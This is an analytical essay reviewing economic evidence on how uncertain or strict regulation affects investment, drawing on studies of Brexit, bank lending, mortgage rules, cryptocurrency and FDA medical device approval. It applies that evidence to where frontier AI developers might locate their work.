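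The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The main estimate leaves out the 43% of cases in which one country invested nothing in the other that year, and including them gives a smaller effect. When Choi and colleagues used the previous year's uncertainty instead of the current year's, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A short delay would produce that result, but so could noisy data.

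Other economists have found weaker effects. Choi and colleagues cite work by Honig, who found that presidential elections had no significant effect on total FDI into advanced economies. Jardet, Jude and Chinn (2022), in *Foreign Direct Investment under Uncertainty*, studied many countries and concluded that global uncertainty matters more than host-country uncertainty. If so, a developer unsure how governments everywhere will treat its models would often gain little certainty by moving.

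### The Brexit referendum

British voters chose to leave the EU in June 2016. For nearly three years afterwards, Britain's trading relationship with the EU stayed the same, but nobody knew what would replace it. Any change in investment during that time must have come from what companies expected.

Breinlich, Leromain and colleagues (2019), in *Voting with Their Money*, counted the acquisitions and new operations that British companies announced in the other 27 EU countries up to March 2019. To estimate how many there would have been without the Brexit referendum, they used the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison from places that the event did not affect. They took the quarterly number of deals between 124 other pairs of countries or regions, and an algorithm chose the weighted average that most closely matched the British figures before the referendum. The weights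 were 52.4% for Swiss deals in the EU, 37.5% for American deals in the EU and 8.6% for Japanese deals in Mexico, with tiny weights for two other pairs.

This average followed the British figures closely from 2010 until the referendum, then diverged from them. The gap is the estimated effect of the vote, and by March 2019 it had reached 311 extra deals, an increase of 17%. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Breinlich and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the other pairs, as if it had held the referendum. The p-value in the table is the share of pairs with a gap at least as large, after adjusting for how well the method had matched each pair before the vote.

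| Type of investment | Estimated effect of the vote | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| British deals in the EU | +17% | 0.024 |
| New operations only | +27% | 0.010 |
| Acquisitions only | +13% | 0.039 |
| Services only | Increase | 0.045 |
| Manufacturing only | No clear change | 0.775 |
| British deals in other OECD countries (mostly rich) | No clear change | 0.75 |
| EU deals in Britain | −9% | 0.097 |

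The version published in 2020 has the same estimates of 17% and about 9%. The results for other OECD countries and for EU deals in Britain are the weakest. For other OECD countries, the artificial comparison matched the real figures badly before the vote, so it can show only that there was no surge. For EU deals in Britain, the gap had closed again by early 2019.

The referendum made British companies' access to EU customers both less certain and likely to get worse, and the expected loss of access explains the pattern better than the uncertainty does. A company that only wanted to avoid unpredictable British policy could have invested in Canada as easily as in France, yet there was no surge outside the EU. The increase in investment in the EU was also confined to services. Breinlich and colleagues suggest that companies may have expected higher barriers there, because the government was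 trying to reduce customs friction for goods while ruling out membership of the EU's single market. The effect in services was about as large without the financial sector, so banks alone don't explain the increase. A company certain in 2016 that it would lose access would have had at least as much reason to open an office in the EU.

Uncertainty probably still affected how and when companies acted. A small subsidiary was a relatively cheap fallback in case the negotiations failed. The gap also widened in late 2018 and early 2019, when Britain might have left without any agreement. But these companies went where their customers were, setting themselves up under EU rules even though Britain was leaving the EU and would no longer be able to influence many of those rules.

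It is also unclear how much investment Britain lost. Breinlich and colleagues value the extra deals at about £21.2 billion, but they treat this as an upper limit on the loss, because companies might not have spent the money at home. Their figures do not show whether a company that opened an office in Dublin closed one in London.

### Does uncertainty at home push investment out?

An AI company thinking of leaving its own country is in a different position from a foreign investor deciding whether to enter. Uncertainty at home could push the company's investment abroad or make the company more cautious everywhere. Economists have found evidence of both effects.

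National totals show no sign that uncertainty at home pushes investment abroad. Choi and colleagues found that uncertainty in the investors' own country also tended to reduce their investment abroad, although the effect was not statistically significant after controlling for other economic conditions. Julio and Yook's result for American elections is consistent with this, but it rests on only four presidential elections, one during the 2008 financial crisis. *Foreign direct investment and economic policy uncertainty in China* likewise reports that uncertainty at home reduced listed Chinese companies' foreign investment.

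Sarkar (2021), in *Policy Uncertainty, Multinational Firms, and Reallocation*, found the opposite among mining companies, which cannot move a mine but can choose which of their mines to invest in next. The companies in his data each owned about 24 mining properties in about four countries. He compared, for instance, what Canadian companies spent in Australia with what other companies spent there, so that changes in Australian conditions would affect both groups. When the index of policy uncertainty in a company's home country doubled, the share of its investment that went abroad rose by 10 percentage points, while its total investment hardly changed. A doubling is a large shock, however, since the index rises by about 25% on average in the year of an approaching election, which corresponds to roughly 6% more spending abroad.

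Sarkar also tried to rule out bad news, rather than uncertainty, as the cause. The effect was the same in optimistic and pessimistic periods. It appeared around elections with uncertain results but not around predictable ones, and it faded as soon as the election was over. This looks like the earlier example of a developer with two possible sites, which builds first where the rules are settled. The money that companies spent on foreign mines during the uncertainty remains invested there after it ends.

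The mining companies that shifted the most investment abroad were those short of money. When a company with a limited budget postpones a project at home, it can spend the money on its next-best project abroad. A company that can already pay for every worthwhile project has no such reason to invest more elsewhere. This may be true of the richest AI developers, but a fixed supply of chips could have the same effect as a limited budget. If unsettled rules hold up a developer's site at home, it may well install its chips in another country.

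Companies also buy more foreign businesses when policy at home is uncertain. Cao, Li and Liu (2019), in *Political Uncertainty and Cross-Border Acquisitions*, found that an approaching election encourages companies to buy businesses in other countries, especially in military allies, free-trade partners and countries with better governance. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Cross-Border Mergers and Acquisitions*, a study of 4,663 deals in 23 countries, estimates the increase at about 6% for a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty at home. But an acquisition only changes who owns a business, so an American developer could buy a laboratory in Paris without moving any researchers out of California.

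The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may cut their investment abroad by less than their investment at home, which would raise the foreign share even as the amount invested abroad fell. This cannot explain the mining results, because the amount mining companies spent abroad also rose. Mining companies may find it easier than most to switch between countries, since their mines depend little on each other. A frontier developer's researchers and data centres are probably harder to separate.

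### Competing countries and access to customers

Nguyen, Kim and Papanastassiou (2018), in *Policy uncertainty, derivatives use, and firm-level FDI*, found that companies invest more in countries where policy is less uncertain than at home. Companies may also compare several foreign countries with each other. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Multinational investment activity under policy uncertainty in host and competing countries*, examined where American companies set up new foreign operations between 2003 and 2021. Policy uncertainty in a country deterred companies from investing there, but uncertainty in competing countries made them more likely to do so. From about 2015, uncertainty in competing countries had the larger effect. This is the best evidence here that uncertainty diverts investment rather than delaying it, and it suggests that a country can gain investment without changing its own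 rules if its rivals become less predictable.

It is less clear that uncertainty alone diverted the investment. In the Korea Economic Institute's *U.S. Policy Uncertainty and South Korean Multinationals’ Investment Decisions*, Lee cites China after 2015 as a country that lost investment because of uncertainty. She mentions uncertainty about the exchange rate and a volatile stock market, but also rising labour and production costs. Higher costs would have sent some companies elsewhere even if Chinese policy had been predictable.

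Access to a large market can also outweigh uncertainty. In April 2025 the American policy uncertainty index reached nearly 600, about six times its long-run average, after new tariffs. Around the same time, the Korean carmaker Hyundai announced a $5.8 billion steel plant in Louisiana. Lee attributes such decisions partly to the size of the American market. Breinlich and colleagues note that Japanese companies in the 1980s invested more in the United States when they faced only the threat of trade barriers. As with Brexit, doubt about future access led companies to invest where their customers were. AI services cross borders more easily than steel or cars, so a frontier developer would have this incentive mainly where a government required local operations as a condition of selling, or where customers insisted on them.

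There is much less evidence that companies move out altogether. These researchers recorded where companies put new money, not whether they relocated. Even the mining companies Sarkar studied kept their home base. There is better evidence that companies delay investment, though some apparent delays may be permanent. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Cross-Border Mergers and Acquisitions* cites research by Bonaime, Gulen and Ion on American acquisitions, which found no sign that deals held back in uncertain periods went ahead later. A country with unsettled rules can therefore lose investment permanently without any other country gaining it.

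## What has unsettled regulation done to finance?

Most studies of cross-border investment measure uncertainty about economic policy in general, but an American mortgage rule can be used to study uncertainty about a single pending regulation. For twenty months, banks knew the rule was coming but not the number in it that mattered most to them.

### A mortgage rule with a missing number

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required lenders to make sure that borrowers could repay their mortgages. If a loan met the criteria for a "qualified mortgage", the lender would have some legal protection if the borrower sued. The Federal Reserve proposed the criteria in May 2011. They included the debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes on debt payments, but the proposal set no limit for it. Lenders guessed that the limit would fall between 36% and 43%. In January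 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had taken over the work, set it at 43%.

Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2015), in *Lending on hold*, examined how banks lent before the mortgage rule was final. Loans with debt-to-income ratios of 37% to 43%, which might or might not qualify, became a smaller share of new mortgages. Loans with ratios below 21%, which would qualify under any likely limit, became a larger share. Both trends reversed once the final rule came out. Gissler and colleagues suggest that banks reacted to the proposal so early because changing their loan approval systems was slow and expensive.

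Gissler and colleagues compared banks with each other to find out whether uncertainty was responsible. Banks and credit unions had sent regulators more than 2,500 letters about the proposal. The researchers measured each bank's uncertainty by the share of words in its letter that expressed uncertainty or negative feeling, and gave banks that sent no letter a score of zero. But a bank might write a worried letter because its whole business was in trouble. They therefore repeated the test using only the part of each score that they could predict from the number of lawsuits against the bank under an older lending law, counting only suits that had ended before 2004. A bank that borrowers had often sued had more reason to care about legal protection, while such old cases should have little to do with its general prospects in 2011. Banks with more of these old lawsuits wrote more worried letters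 and cut lending more.

The size of the cut depends on which banks are compared. Across all banks, one whose uncertainty was a standard deviation above the average made 1.57 standard deviations fewer loans a month in the 37% to 43% range. Among only the banks that had sent letters, the figure was 0.15. The smaller figure is more believable, because the banks that sent letters were mostly large and may have differed from the rest in other ways. Mortgage lending was growing in most categories at the time, so the uncertain banks were falling behind their rivals. Some of the borrowers they turned away may have found loans elsewhere.

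In the version published a year later, Gissler and colleagues (2016) describe the relationship as a correlation and their evidence as "suggestive". They consider other explanations, including banks' fear that the government-backed companies that buy mortgages would make them take back bad loans. Among the banks that sent letters, the more uncertain ones also cut their safest loans at least as much as the loans near the missing limit, which the missing limit alone cannot explain.

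The study does not fully separate uncertainty from stringency either. A bank that was sure the rule would be costly would also have written a negative letter, and a bank with a long history of lawsuits had the most to lose from a strict rule. The final limit was the most lenient that lenders had expected, so lending may have recovered because the rule was mild as well as because the uncertainty ended.

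The banks kept lending but favoured loans that would be acceptable under any version of the rule. An AI developer that doesn't yet know which models a law will cover could similarly favour models clearly too small to be covered. But a bank makes thousands of small decisions and can change course within weeks, whereas a frontier developer commits a large part of its compute to a few models.

### Uncertainty that follows a bank into other states

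The mortgage rule applied throughout the United States, so banks could not avoid it by lending in another state. *Policy Uncertainty and Bank Mortgage Credit* (Kara and Yook, 2019) studied uncertainty that arose in one state at a time, using 323 elections for governor between 1990 and 2014. It focused on "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for the government-backed companies to buy. Because banks usually have to keep these loans, jumbo lending is harder to reverse than ordinary mortgage lending.

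Banks took on about 11% to 20% less in jumbo mortgages than usual in the three quarters before an election for governor in their home state. (Kara and Yook report a fall of 13% to 25%, but they converted their logarithmic estimates with the formula for an increase.) Banks cut more before close races and when a term limit kept the sitting governor from running again. State-licensed banks, whose regulators the governor helps to choose, cut more than nationally licensed banks.

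Banks also made these cuts in states that had no election. Kara and Yook compared banks lending in the same state and quarter but headquartered in different states, so weak local demand cannot explain the difference. An election in North Carolina could therefore make large mortgages scarcer in Georgia, where the rules were not in doubt.

Unlike the banks, Sarkar's mining companies invested more abroad when policy at home was uncertain. This may be because a mine's prospects depend mostly on the rules where it is located, whereas a new governor could change the taxes and supervision of a whole bank, which the bank could not escape by lending in another state. An American AI developer could be in either position. If it is unsure what Washington will require of it regardless of where it trains its models, it may postpone a site in Europe as readily as one at home. If it is unsure only whether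 it will get permits in Virginia, it has a reason to build in Europe first.

### Banks after the Brexit vote

Breinlich and colleagues found that the Brexit referendum led British companies in general to set up more operations in the EU. Banks had a particular reason to do so. While Britain belonged to the EU, a bank licensed in London could serve customers in every member state, an arrangement called passporting. From June 2016, banks did not know whether they would keep that right or get something similar, and they lost it at the end of 2020.

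Many people expected large numbers of finance jobs to leave Britain after Brexit. Before the referendum, the head of JPMorgan said the bank could move 4,000 jobs out of the country (Insurance Journal, 2026). BusinessLIVE's *Bank of England puts a number on City’s Brexit jobs bloodbath* (2017) collected forecasts of total losses ranging from 30,000 to 232,000 jobs. According to Central Banking's *BoE’s Woods*, a deputy governor of the Bank of England expected 10,000 losses on the first day and considered 75,000 plausible in the long term.

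In 2024, Michael Mainelli, then Lord Mayor of the City of London, the capital's financial district, said that the City had lost almost 40,000 jobs, The London Economic reported. The two most detailed counts are much lower. The consultancy EY (2022) tracked the public statements of 222 of the largest financial firms in Britain. Hamre and Wright (2021), in *Brexit & the City*, also searched official registers and media reports.

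| Forecast or count | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Head of the London Stock Exchange, January 2017 | Up to 232,000 lost |
| Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, if Britain left on hard terms | 75,000 lost |
| Bruegel, a think tank, February 2017 | About 30,000 lost |
| Bank of England, for the first day | 10,000 lost |
| Firms' announced plans in 2016, counted by EY | 12,500 to move |
| Firms' announced plans by March 2022, counted by EY | Just over 7,000 to move |
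| Hamre and Wright, April 2021 | About 7,400 moved or hired locally |
| Mainelli, 2024 | Almost 40,000 lost |

The low counts are probably too low. EY included only what large firms said in public, and Hamre and Wright had staff numbers for only about 70 of the more than 440 firms they identified. Mainelli's figure rests on his conversations with firms and his reading of trends. It includes 10,000 jobs in Dublin, where EY counted about 1,200. Even if he is right, the City's workforce grew overall, from the 525,000 he gives for 2016 to 676,000 in 2026. It might have grown faster without Brexit. Insurance Journal reports that Britain has lost market share since 2015 in 10 of 12 categories of international finance. It also reports that the effect of Brexit is hard to separate from the effects of the pandemic, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and Trump's changes to trade and security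 arrangements.

Firms moved licences and assets on a much larger scale than people. Hamre and Wright found that about 90% of the 50 largest banks in Britain moved something to the EU. Ten banks moved assets worth more than £900 billion, nearly a tenth of the British banking system, but no firm moved more than 10% of its staff. JPMorgan transferred £176 billion to Frankfurt but moved only 400 to 500 people, and it now plans a London tower for up to 12,000 employees.

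The timing helps to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of lost access. The number of jobs that firms planned to move was highest in 2016, when they knew least about the terms, and fell as the terms became clearer. But the number of firms planning to move something rose from 53 in March 2017 to 95 four years later, and the assets involved rose from about £800 billion in early 2019 to £1.3 trillion. More firms announced transfers in the last months of 2020, after learning that the trade deal would give finance no concessions. Uncertainty seems to have increased the number of jobs firms planned to move, while the loss of access, first expected and then certain, seems to have led them to move assets. The fall in planned job moves may have other causes too, since Hamre and Wright note that EU supervisors at first let firms open with very few staff and that the pandemic delayed some relocations.

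According to Hamre and Wright, most of the largest firms had in effect made their moves by 2018, before the terms were settled, because a bank without a licence when passporting ended would have had to stop serving many of its European clients. A bank could open a subsidiary first and decide later how much business to put into it, much as the developer in the earlier example prepares a site before it knows the rules.

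The banks chose subsidiaries because a branch of a bank from outside the EU cannot serve customers across the whole union, whereas a subsidiary licensed in one member state can, as Enria (2022) explains in *The desks mapping review*. Enria was then head of banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB), which examined 264 trading desks at seven of the newly arrived banks. About 70% of the desks passed their risk back to the parent group through mirror-image trades. This let a bank keep its traders together in London while its European customers dealt with a European company. Enria worried that such a company could be an "empty shell", which might be left with large risky positions and nobody on hand to wind them down if the parent failed.

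The ECB pressed banks to put more staff in the EU. The ECB's *Post-Brexit stocktake and the way forward* (2023) describes plans to make banks run their 56 most important trading desks with senior traders and risk controls inside the EU. The number of traders on these desks would rise from 174 to 306. By then, banks were mostly hiring people in the EU rather than moving them from London. The transfer of legal entities was turning into diversion, as new jobs that might once have gone to London went to Paris or Frankfurt. London still kept much of the business. The City of London Corporation's *Despite successful UK diversification, EU and UK Capital Markets remain strongly interconnected* (2026) reports that EU banking activity involving British institutions has grown by 60% since the referendum.

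AI developers could copy the banks wherever a law applies to everyone who sells in a jurisdiction, regardless of where the product was made. A developer could open a small European company to sign contracts and answer to regulators while continuing to train its models in the United States. The developer would move researchers and compute to Europe only if the regulator insisted, as the ECB did with traders, or if the developer had another reason to move them.

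### Cryptocurrency

The most insistent complaints about unsettled rules have come from cryptocurrency companies. The United States had no comprehensive law for them, and its two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), sued companies under older laws. Blockworks' *US Losing Ground on Blockchain Developer Share* mentions their cases against Binance, a large exchange, and relays an industry argument that clear and supportive rules would attract developers. The EU adopted a single regulation, MiCA, in 2023, and most of it took effect at the end of 2024. It lets a company licensed in one member state operate in all of them.

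The best-known evidence that uncertainty drove people out of the United States comes from Electric Capital, a firm that invests in cryptocurrency. Its *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* (2024) put the American share of the world's cryptocurrency programmers at 19%, about half its 2015 level. In Fortune (2024), one of the firm's partners blamed much, but not all, of the decline on uncertainty created by the SEC.

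The American share could have fallen without any programmers leaving. Even with the same number in the United States, the share would have dropped from 39% to 19% if the number elsewhere had slightly less than tripled, which is quite plausible because the industry grew enormously in those years. The location data are also incomplete, since they come from the profiles of about 110,000 of the 366,000 programmers. Different editions of the data are also inconsistent. The American share of 26% that the partner gave in January 2024 is higher than the nearly 25% that a later edition gives for all of North America in 2023.

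The timing does not fit the explanation well either. The Defiant's *Developers Are Leaving the United States and Europe for Asia* gives North America's share of developers as 45% in 2015, 27% in 2022 and 23% in 2024. The share fell by about 2.6 percentage points a year up to 2022 and 2 points a year afterwards, so the decline did not accelerate when regulators sued the largest exchanges in 2023. Europe also lost share to Asia, even though it was settling its rules. Lower wages and a growing supply of programmers in Asia could explain much of the shift.

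The United States has since clarified part of its law through the Genius Act, which Congress passed in 2025 to regulate stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. A broader bill, the Clarity Act, would have set rules for the whole sector for the first time, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that the bill received 49 of the 60 Senate votes it needed on September 15, 2026. PYMNTS's *Crypto Lost Its Clarity. Here’s How Industry and Government Are Rebuilding* (2026) describes how the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC then proceeded with their own measures. Companies may find these measures easier to follow than a series of lawsuits, but a later administration could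 undo them more easily than a law.

Electric Capital's count dates from October 2024, before the Genius Act passed and most of the EU's regulation applied, so it cannot show whether programmers return when rules become clear. Even good figures would be weak evidence about frontier AI, because a person can write cryptocurrency software on a laptop in almost any country, while a frontier developer needs access to a very large data centre.

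### Lending and lighter rules

The effect of stringency on bank lending is easier to measure. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked lending and investment in 120 countries by banks from 26 countries between 1996 and 2007. They took the strictness of each country's rules from three worldwide surveys of bank regulators. The surveys recorded rules already in force, such as limits on the businesses a bank may enter and minimum capital requirements, so the study concerns stringency, not uncertainty.

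Houston and colleagues found that bank money flowed from countries with strict rules to countries with lighter ones. Banks' foreign claims (loans and other assets held abroad) grew by an average of 2.9% a year. Other things being equal, the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities could expect 2.25% more inflow a year than the country with the most. Among 301 large banks, those from stricter countries were more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules. Governments may have changed their rules in response to the flows. To reduce the risk of confusing cause and effect, Houston and colleagues checked whether a country's flows changed when its rules did, and the pattern held.

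Light rules attracted much more lending in rich countries with secure property rights and strong legal protection for creditors. Banks wanted courts that would help them recover their money, as well as freedom in how they lent. A rise of one standard deviation in creditors' rights was associated with 6% faster growth in inflows, a larger effect than that of any single banking rule in the same study.

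This movement towards lighter rules differs from what banks did after the Brexit vote, when they accepted an additional, demanding supervisor to keep their customers. A frontier developer may face both incentives if strict rules make training more expensive in a large market where it also wants to sell. It could train its models elsewhere and sell them through a local company, unless the market's rules also cover how it trained them.

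Banks can shift their lending gradually by letting loans in one country run out and making new ones in another. The nearest equivalent in AI is rented compute, since a developer can let a contract lapse and sign the next one abroad if it can find enough chips there. A developer that owns its data centres can't move as easily, so it has even more reason than a bank to care about property rights and reliable courts.

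## What has unsettled regulation done to drugs and medical devices?

A company that makes heart valves must satisfy a regulator before it sells a new design, and a safety rule might require the same of a frontier developer. A bank, by contrast, doesn't need a regulator's approval for each loan. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs since 1938 and new medical devices since 1976.

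The FDA's requirements for drugs are fairly settled, and companies usually know they will need three rounds of clinical trials. Devices vary so much that the FDA has no single set of instructions for testing them. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, gives the example of Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts. In 2002 the company believed approval was near, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

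### The cost of going first

Stern studied 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007 and eventually got it. The FDA sorts such devices into narrow product codes, such as one for drug-coated stents, the mesh tubes that hold arteries open. In each code, Stern compared the first device with the first rival submitted after the FDA had approved it, because only then was there a precedent to follow. The first device took 34% longer (7.2 months) to win approval, after adjusting for the year, the medical specialty, the maker's experience with the FDA and any right to a faster review. For 693 drugs she found the reverse, since each later place in the queue for a given type of drug lengthened the wait by about 2%.

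Bringing a high-risk device to market costs an average of $94 million, according to a survey of about a fifth of device companies. If investors expect a return of 11.5% a year, tying up that money for another 7.2 months costs them about $6.7 million, or 7% of the total. The published version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), gives the same percentage and calls it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The calculation leaves out what a company spends while it waits. But the first device has the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, which may be worth more than the delay costs.

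Stern concludes that unclear application requirements explain more of the delay than the time reviewers need to understand a new technology. She studied about 180 heart devices, which she sorted into eight groups by function, such as pacemakers and stents. Some groups contain several product codes because the FDA created new ones when designs changed. For instance, it approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984 and began giving some later designs new codes in 1997, when its reviewers already understood the technology. The first device in a new code still took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer, while being the first in the whole group made no measurable difference.

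However, this test is weak evidence against an effect of novelty. With only eight groups, the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 months in either direction. Some design changes may also be hard to assess even when the basic technology is familiar.

Stern's evidence from published guidelines is more direct. Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA issued four documents explaining how it would judge particular heart devices. The one for drug-coated stents appeared after companies had applied for approval of five such stents.

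| Device | Average approval time before guidelines (months) | Average approval time after guidelines (months) | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Other stents | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Catheters for treating heart tissue | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

Only 15 of these 64 applications came after the guidelines. Stern also matched each device with two similar ones that never had guidelines, and estimated that the guidelines cut approval times by 6.1 months, or about 40%. The true effect may be smaller. The FDA may write guidelines once its reviewers have worked out how to assess a device, in which case reviews would have become faster anyway. Recent approvals also look faster than they should, because the slowest recent applications are still awaiting a decision and are missing from the data. Stern ended her main sample in 2007 to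 avoid this bias, but could not when studying guidelines issued later. Matching devices by year of application should reduce this bias.

Small companies made a smaller share of the first heart devices than of later ones. Private companies with annual revenue below $500 million and no large parent made 7% to 17% of the first devices and 14% to 23% of the later ones, depending on how Stern defined the group. The samples are small, so chance could explain the difference, but it fits the theory that delay and uncertainty are hardest on companies short of money. Stern could not count the devices that companies abandoned or never developed, because her data cover only approved ones.

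The 7.2 months is an average, so a company can budget for it. That makes it part of the expected cost of the rules, even if unclear requirements cause it. Guidelines may reduce both this cost and the uncertainty without lowering the standard for approval. Stern did not examine whether devices approved under the guidelines were as safe as earlier ones.

### What lighter rules did

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for established types of device. The FDA moved some types, such as soft contact lenses, from the high-risk class to a middle class, where a maker has to show only that its device is similar to one already on sale. It moved others, such as ventilator tubing, from the middle class to the lowest, where makers mainly have to register. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones whose class did not change, or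 changed later.

When devices left the high-risk class, patent filings and applications to the FDA tripled relative to the comparison group. The number of companies seeking their first approval rose tenfold. Moves to the lowest class increased patent filings by 40% and cut the price of medical procedures that used the devices by 25%. Reports of serious harm did not rise significantly when devices left the high-risk class, and they fell when devices moved to the lowest class. Rogers suggests that this is because FDA approval shields makers from some lawsuits, so makers that no longer need approval have more reason to prevent injuries.

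These results suggest that companies care more about how demanding the requirements are than about how clear they are. Rogers cites an industry estimate that FDA review costs a company $75 million on average in the high-risk class and $24 million in the moderate-risk class, a difference of $51 million. Being first with a type of device costs $6.7 million by Stern's estimate, or about $16 million if each month of delay also costs the $1.3 million that Rogers cites. But moving to a lower-risk class probably reduces uncertainty too, since it is easier to predict whether a device resembles an existing one than what kind of trial the FDA will want. The study also provides little evidence about entirely new technology, because the FDA relaxes its rules only for types of device that have been in use for some time.

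Companies responded in advance when they had reason to expect lighter rules. When they had asked the FDA for the change themselves, patent filings rose in the year before the announcement. Filings did not rise before changes the FDA initiated itself, whose timing companies describe as unpredictable. The FDA took about ten years to make the change for contact lenses.

Slow reviews may also discourage drug development. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found that types of drug whose reviews had taken three months longer had, on average, one fewer drug in development. However, the slow reviews may not be the cause, because drugs for difficult diseases may take longer both to develop and to review.

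### Where devices go on sale first

Device companies often respond to different national rules by choosing where to launch a product first. For years, the EU let private organisations certify that high-risk devices were safe, while the FDA also required proof that they worked, which often meant large trials. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) examines stents for heart arteries from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents sold in both places reached Europe 10 months earlier. Many device manufacturers were American, so they were launching abroad without moving their companies.

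In *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024) used FDA records to trace 230 devices the agency approved between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 184 (80%) launched in another country first. The share among all new devices is probably higher, because the records leave out devices that never reached the United States.

For the 121 devices with known dates, the median gap between foreign and American approval was 5.1 years. The FDA's review took a median of just under a year, so most of the gap came before companies applied. They may have spent that time running the trials the FDA required or deciding whether American sales would justify the cost. Since companies knew the FDA would want more evidence, strict requirements probably explain more of the gap than uncertainty does. But not knowing which trial to run could also have delayed applications,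 as it did at Acorn.

The number of devices launched first in the United States rose from 2 in 2013 to 12 in 2023. Kadakia and colleagues think American efforts to speed up approval may have contributed. The EU also adopted a stricter device law in 2017 and then repeatedly postponed its deadlines, so companies may have been avoiding either the stricter requirements or the uncertainty about when they would apply. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that until recently, the evidence that delays under the EU law reduce innovation came largely from companies' own reports. It cites two newer works, an economic model and another survey of manufacturers, but neither directly records where companies moved their launches.

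Companies can also choose where to first test a device on patients. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that Edwards Lifesciences, an American company, won European approval for an artificial heart valve four years before the FDA approved it. The FDA later began allowing small early trials of some new devices, and its head of devices said companies were starting to choose the United States for these trials.

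Europe got the devices first but still benefited from the stricter American rules. Grennan and Town found that European doctors used a stent more, and more consistently, while it was in trials for American approval. They found no such pattern for stents that were not in those trials. They estimate that the EU would have gained from requiring more testing itself. A country with lighter rules can therefore attract early launches while relying on another country's regulator for evidence about whether the products work.

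### Britain's cancelled laboratories

The American drug company Merck (2023), known in Britain as MSD, announced in November 2023 that it had begun building a research centre in London. It abandoned the £1 billion project in September 2025. Eli Lilly also paused a planned London laboratory that month, according to a newspaper list that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published as evidence.

| Project | Decision | Main reasons given | What happened next |
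|---|---|---|---|
| Merck research centre, London | Cancelled in September 2025 | Global restructuring, low spending on medicines | Merck did not return |
| AstraZeneca offices, Cambridge | Paused in September 2025 | Loss of a British patent, global review of sites | Restarted in 2026 |
| AstraZeneca vaccine plant, near Liverpool | Cancelled in January 2025 | Reduced government support | Not included in the 2026 restart |
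| Merck animal-health site, Milton Keynes | Closure announced in 2023 | Difficulty exporting to the EU after Brexit | Technology to move to Austria and Spain |

*Pharma company Merck scraps planned £1bn research hub in London* (Carey, 2025) reported that Merck blamed a lack of investment in the sector and British drug prices for the cancellation, and would move the research to existing sites, mainly in the United States. In evidence to members of parliament the following week, Ben Lucas, the head of Merck's British business, also cited the company's move of $3 billion into new areas of research and its research division's decision not to go ahead in London (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said that the quality of British science had not been a factor. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Life Sciences* (2025) linked the decision to Merck's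 plan to cut 6,000 jobs worldwide.

AstraZeneca's explanation was not entirely consistent. Its British president, Tom Keith-Roach, told the committee that the difficulty of getting the National Health Service (NHS) to adopt new medicines was not the main reason for three recent decisions to stop or pause British projects. He cited the loss of a patent on the company's largest product in Britain and a review of its sites worldwide. GDN Online reports that AstraZeneca had dropped the vaccine plant over a cut in government support. But Keith-Roach and Lucas both agreed when an MP later suggested that NHS pricing and adoption of medicines were the main problem. The same MP, who had worked on two earlier pricing agreements, asked whether the announcements were part of a negotiation. The companies and their industry body replied that investment had been weakening for years.

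The NHS judges whether a drug is worth its price by the cost of each additional year of healthy life. The companies complained that the threshold for that cost had not changed since 1999, and that they had to pay back part of their NHS revenue. The repayment rate for newer medicines was 22.9% of sales in 2025, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca restarts £300M investment in UK, but Merck not budging*. Talks on reducing these payments failed in the summer of 2025.

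Uncertainty probably made matters worse. The industry's total repayments had grown from hundreds of millions of pounds to more than £3 billion a year in about five years, and Keith-Roach wanted to know what would happen after 2028. Lucas said Merck's American executives doubted British promises because they had "heard that plan before". But the timing of Merck's withdrawal suggests that uncertainty was not the main problem. Merck announced it after the talks had failed, when it had less reason to hope for higher prices. Uncertainty would have given the company a stronger reason to hold back while the talks were still going on. The timing is not conclusive, because Lucas said the decision had been a long time in the making.

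Fierce Pharma reports that Britain later agreed with the United States to pay 25% more for new drugs in return for a three-year exemption from American drug tariffs. Britain also cut the repayment rate to 14.5% for 2026. AstraZeneca then restarted the Cambridge project and promised another £100 million for a site in Macclesfield. Its chief executive credited the agreement, according to Cleanroom Technology's *AstraZeneca unfreezes abandoned UK projects and proceeds with £300m investment*.

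The agreement both settled prices and raised them, so AstraZeneca may have been waiting for certainty, higher prices, or both when it paused and later restarted. If Britain had instead committed itself to the old prices for ten years, the uncertainty would have gone, but AstraZeneca might still have stayed away. The German company BioNTech, which had a ten-year, £1 billion partnership with the British government, said that its plans remained on track. That partnership offered predictability, but it also promised faster trials of BioNTech's cancer treatments.

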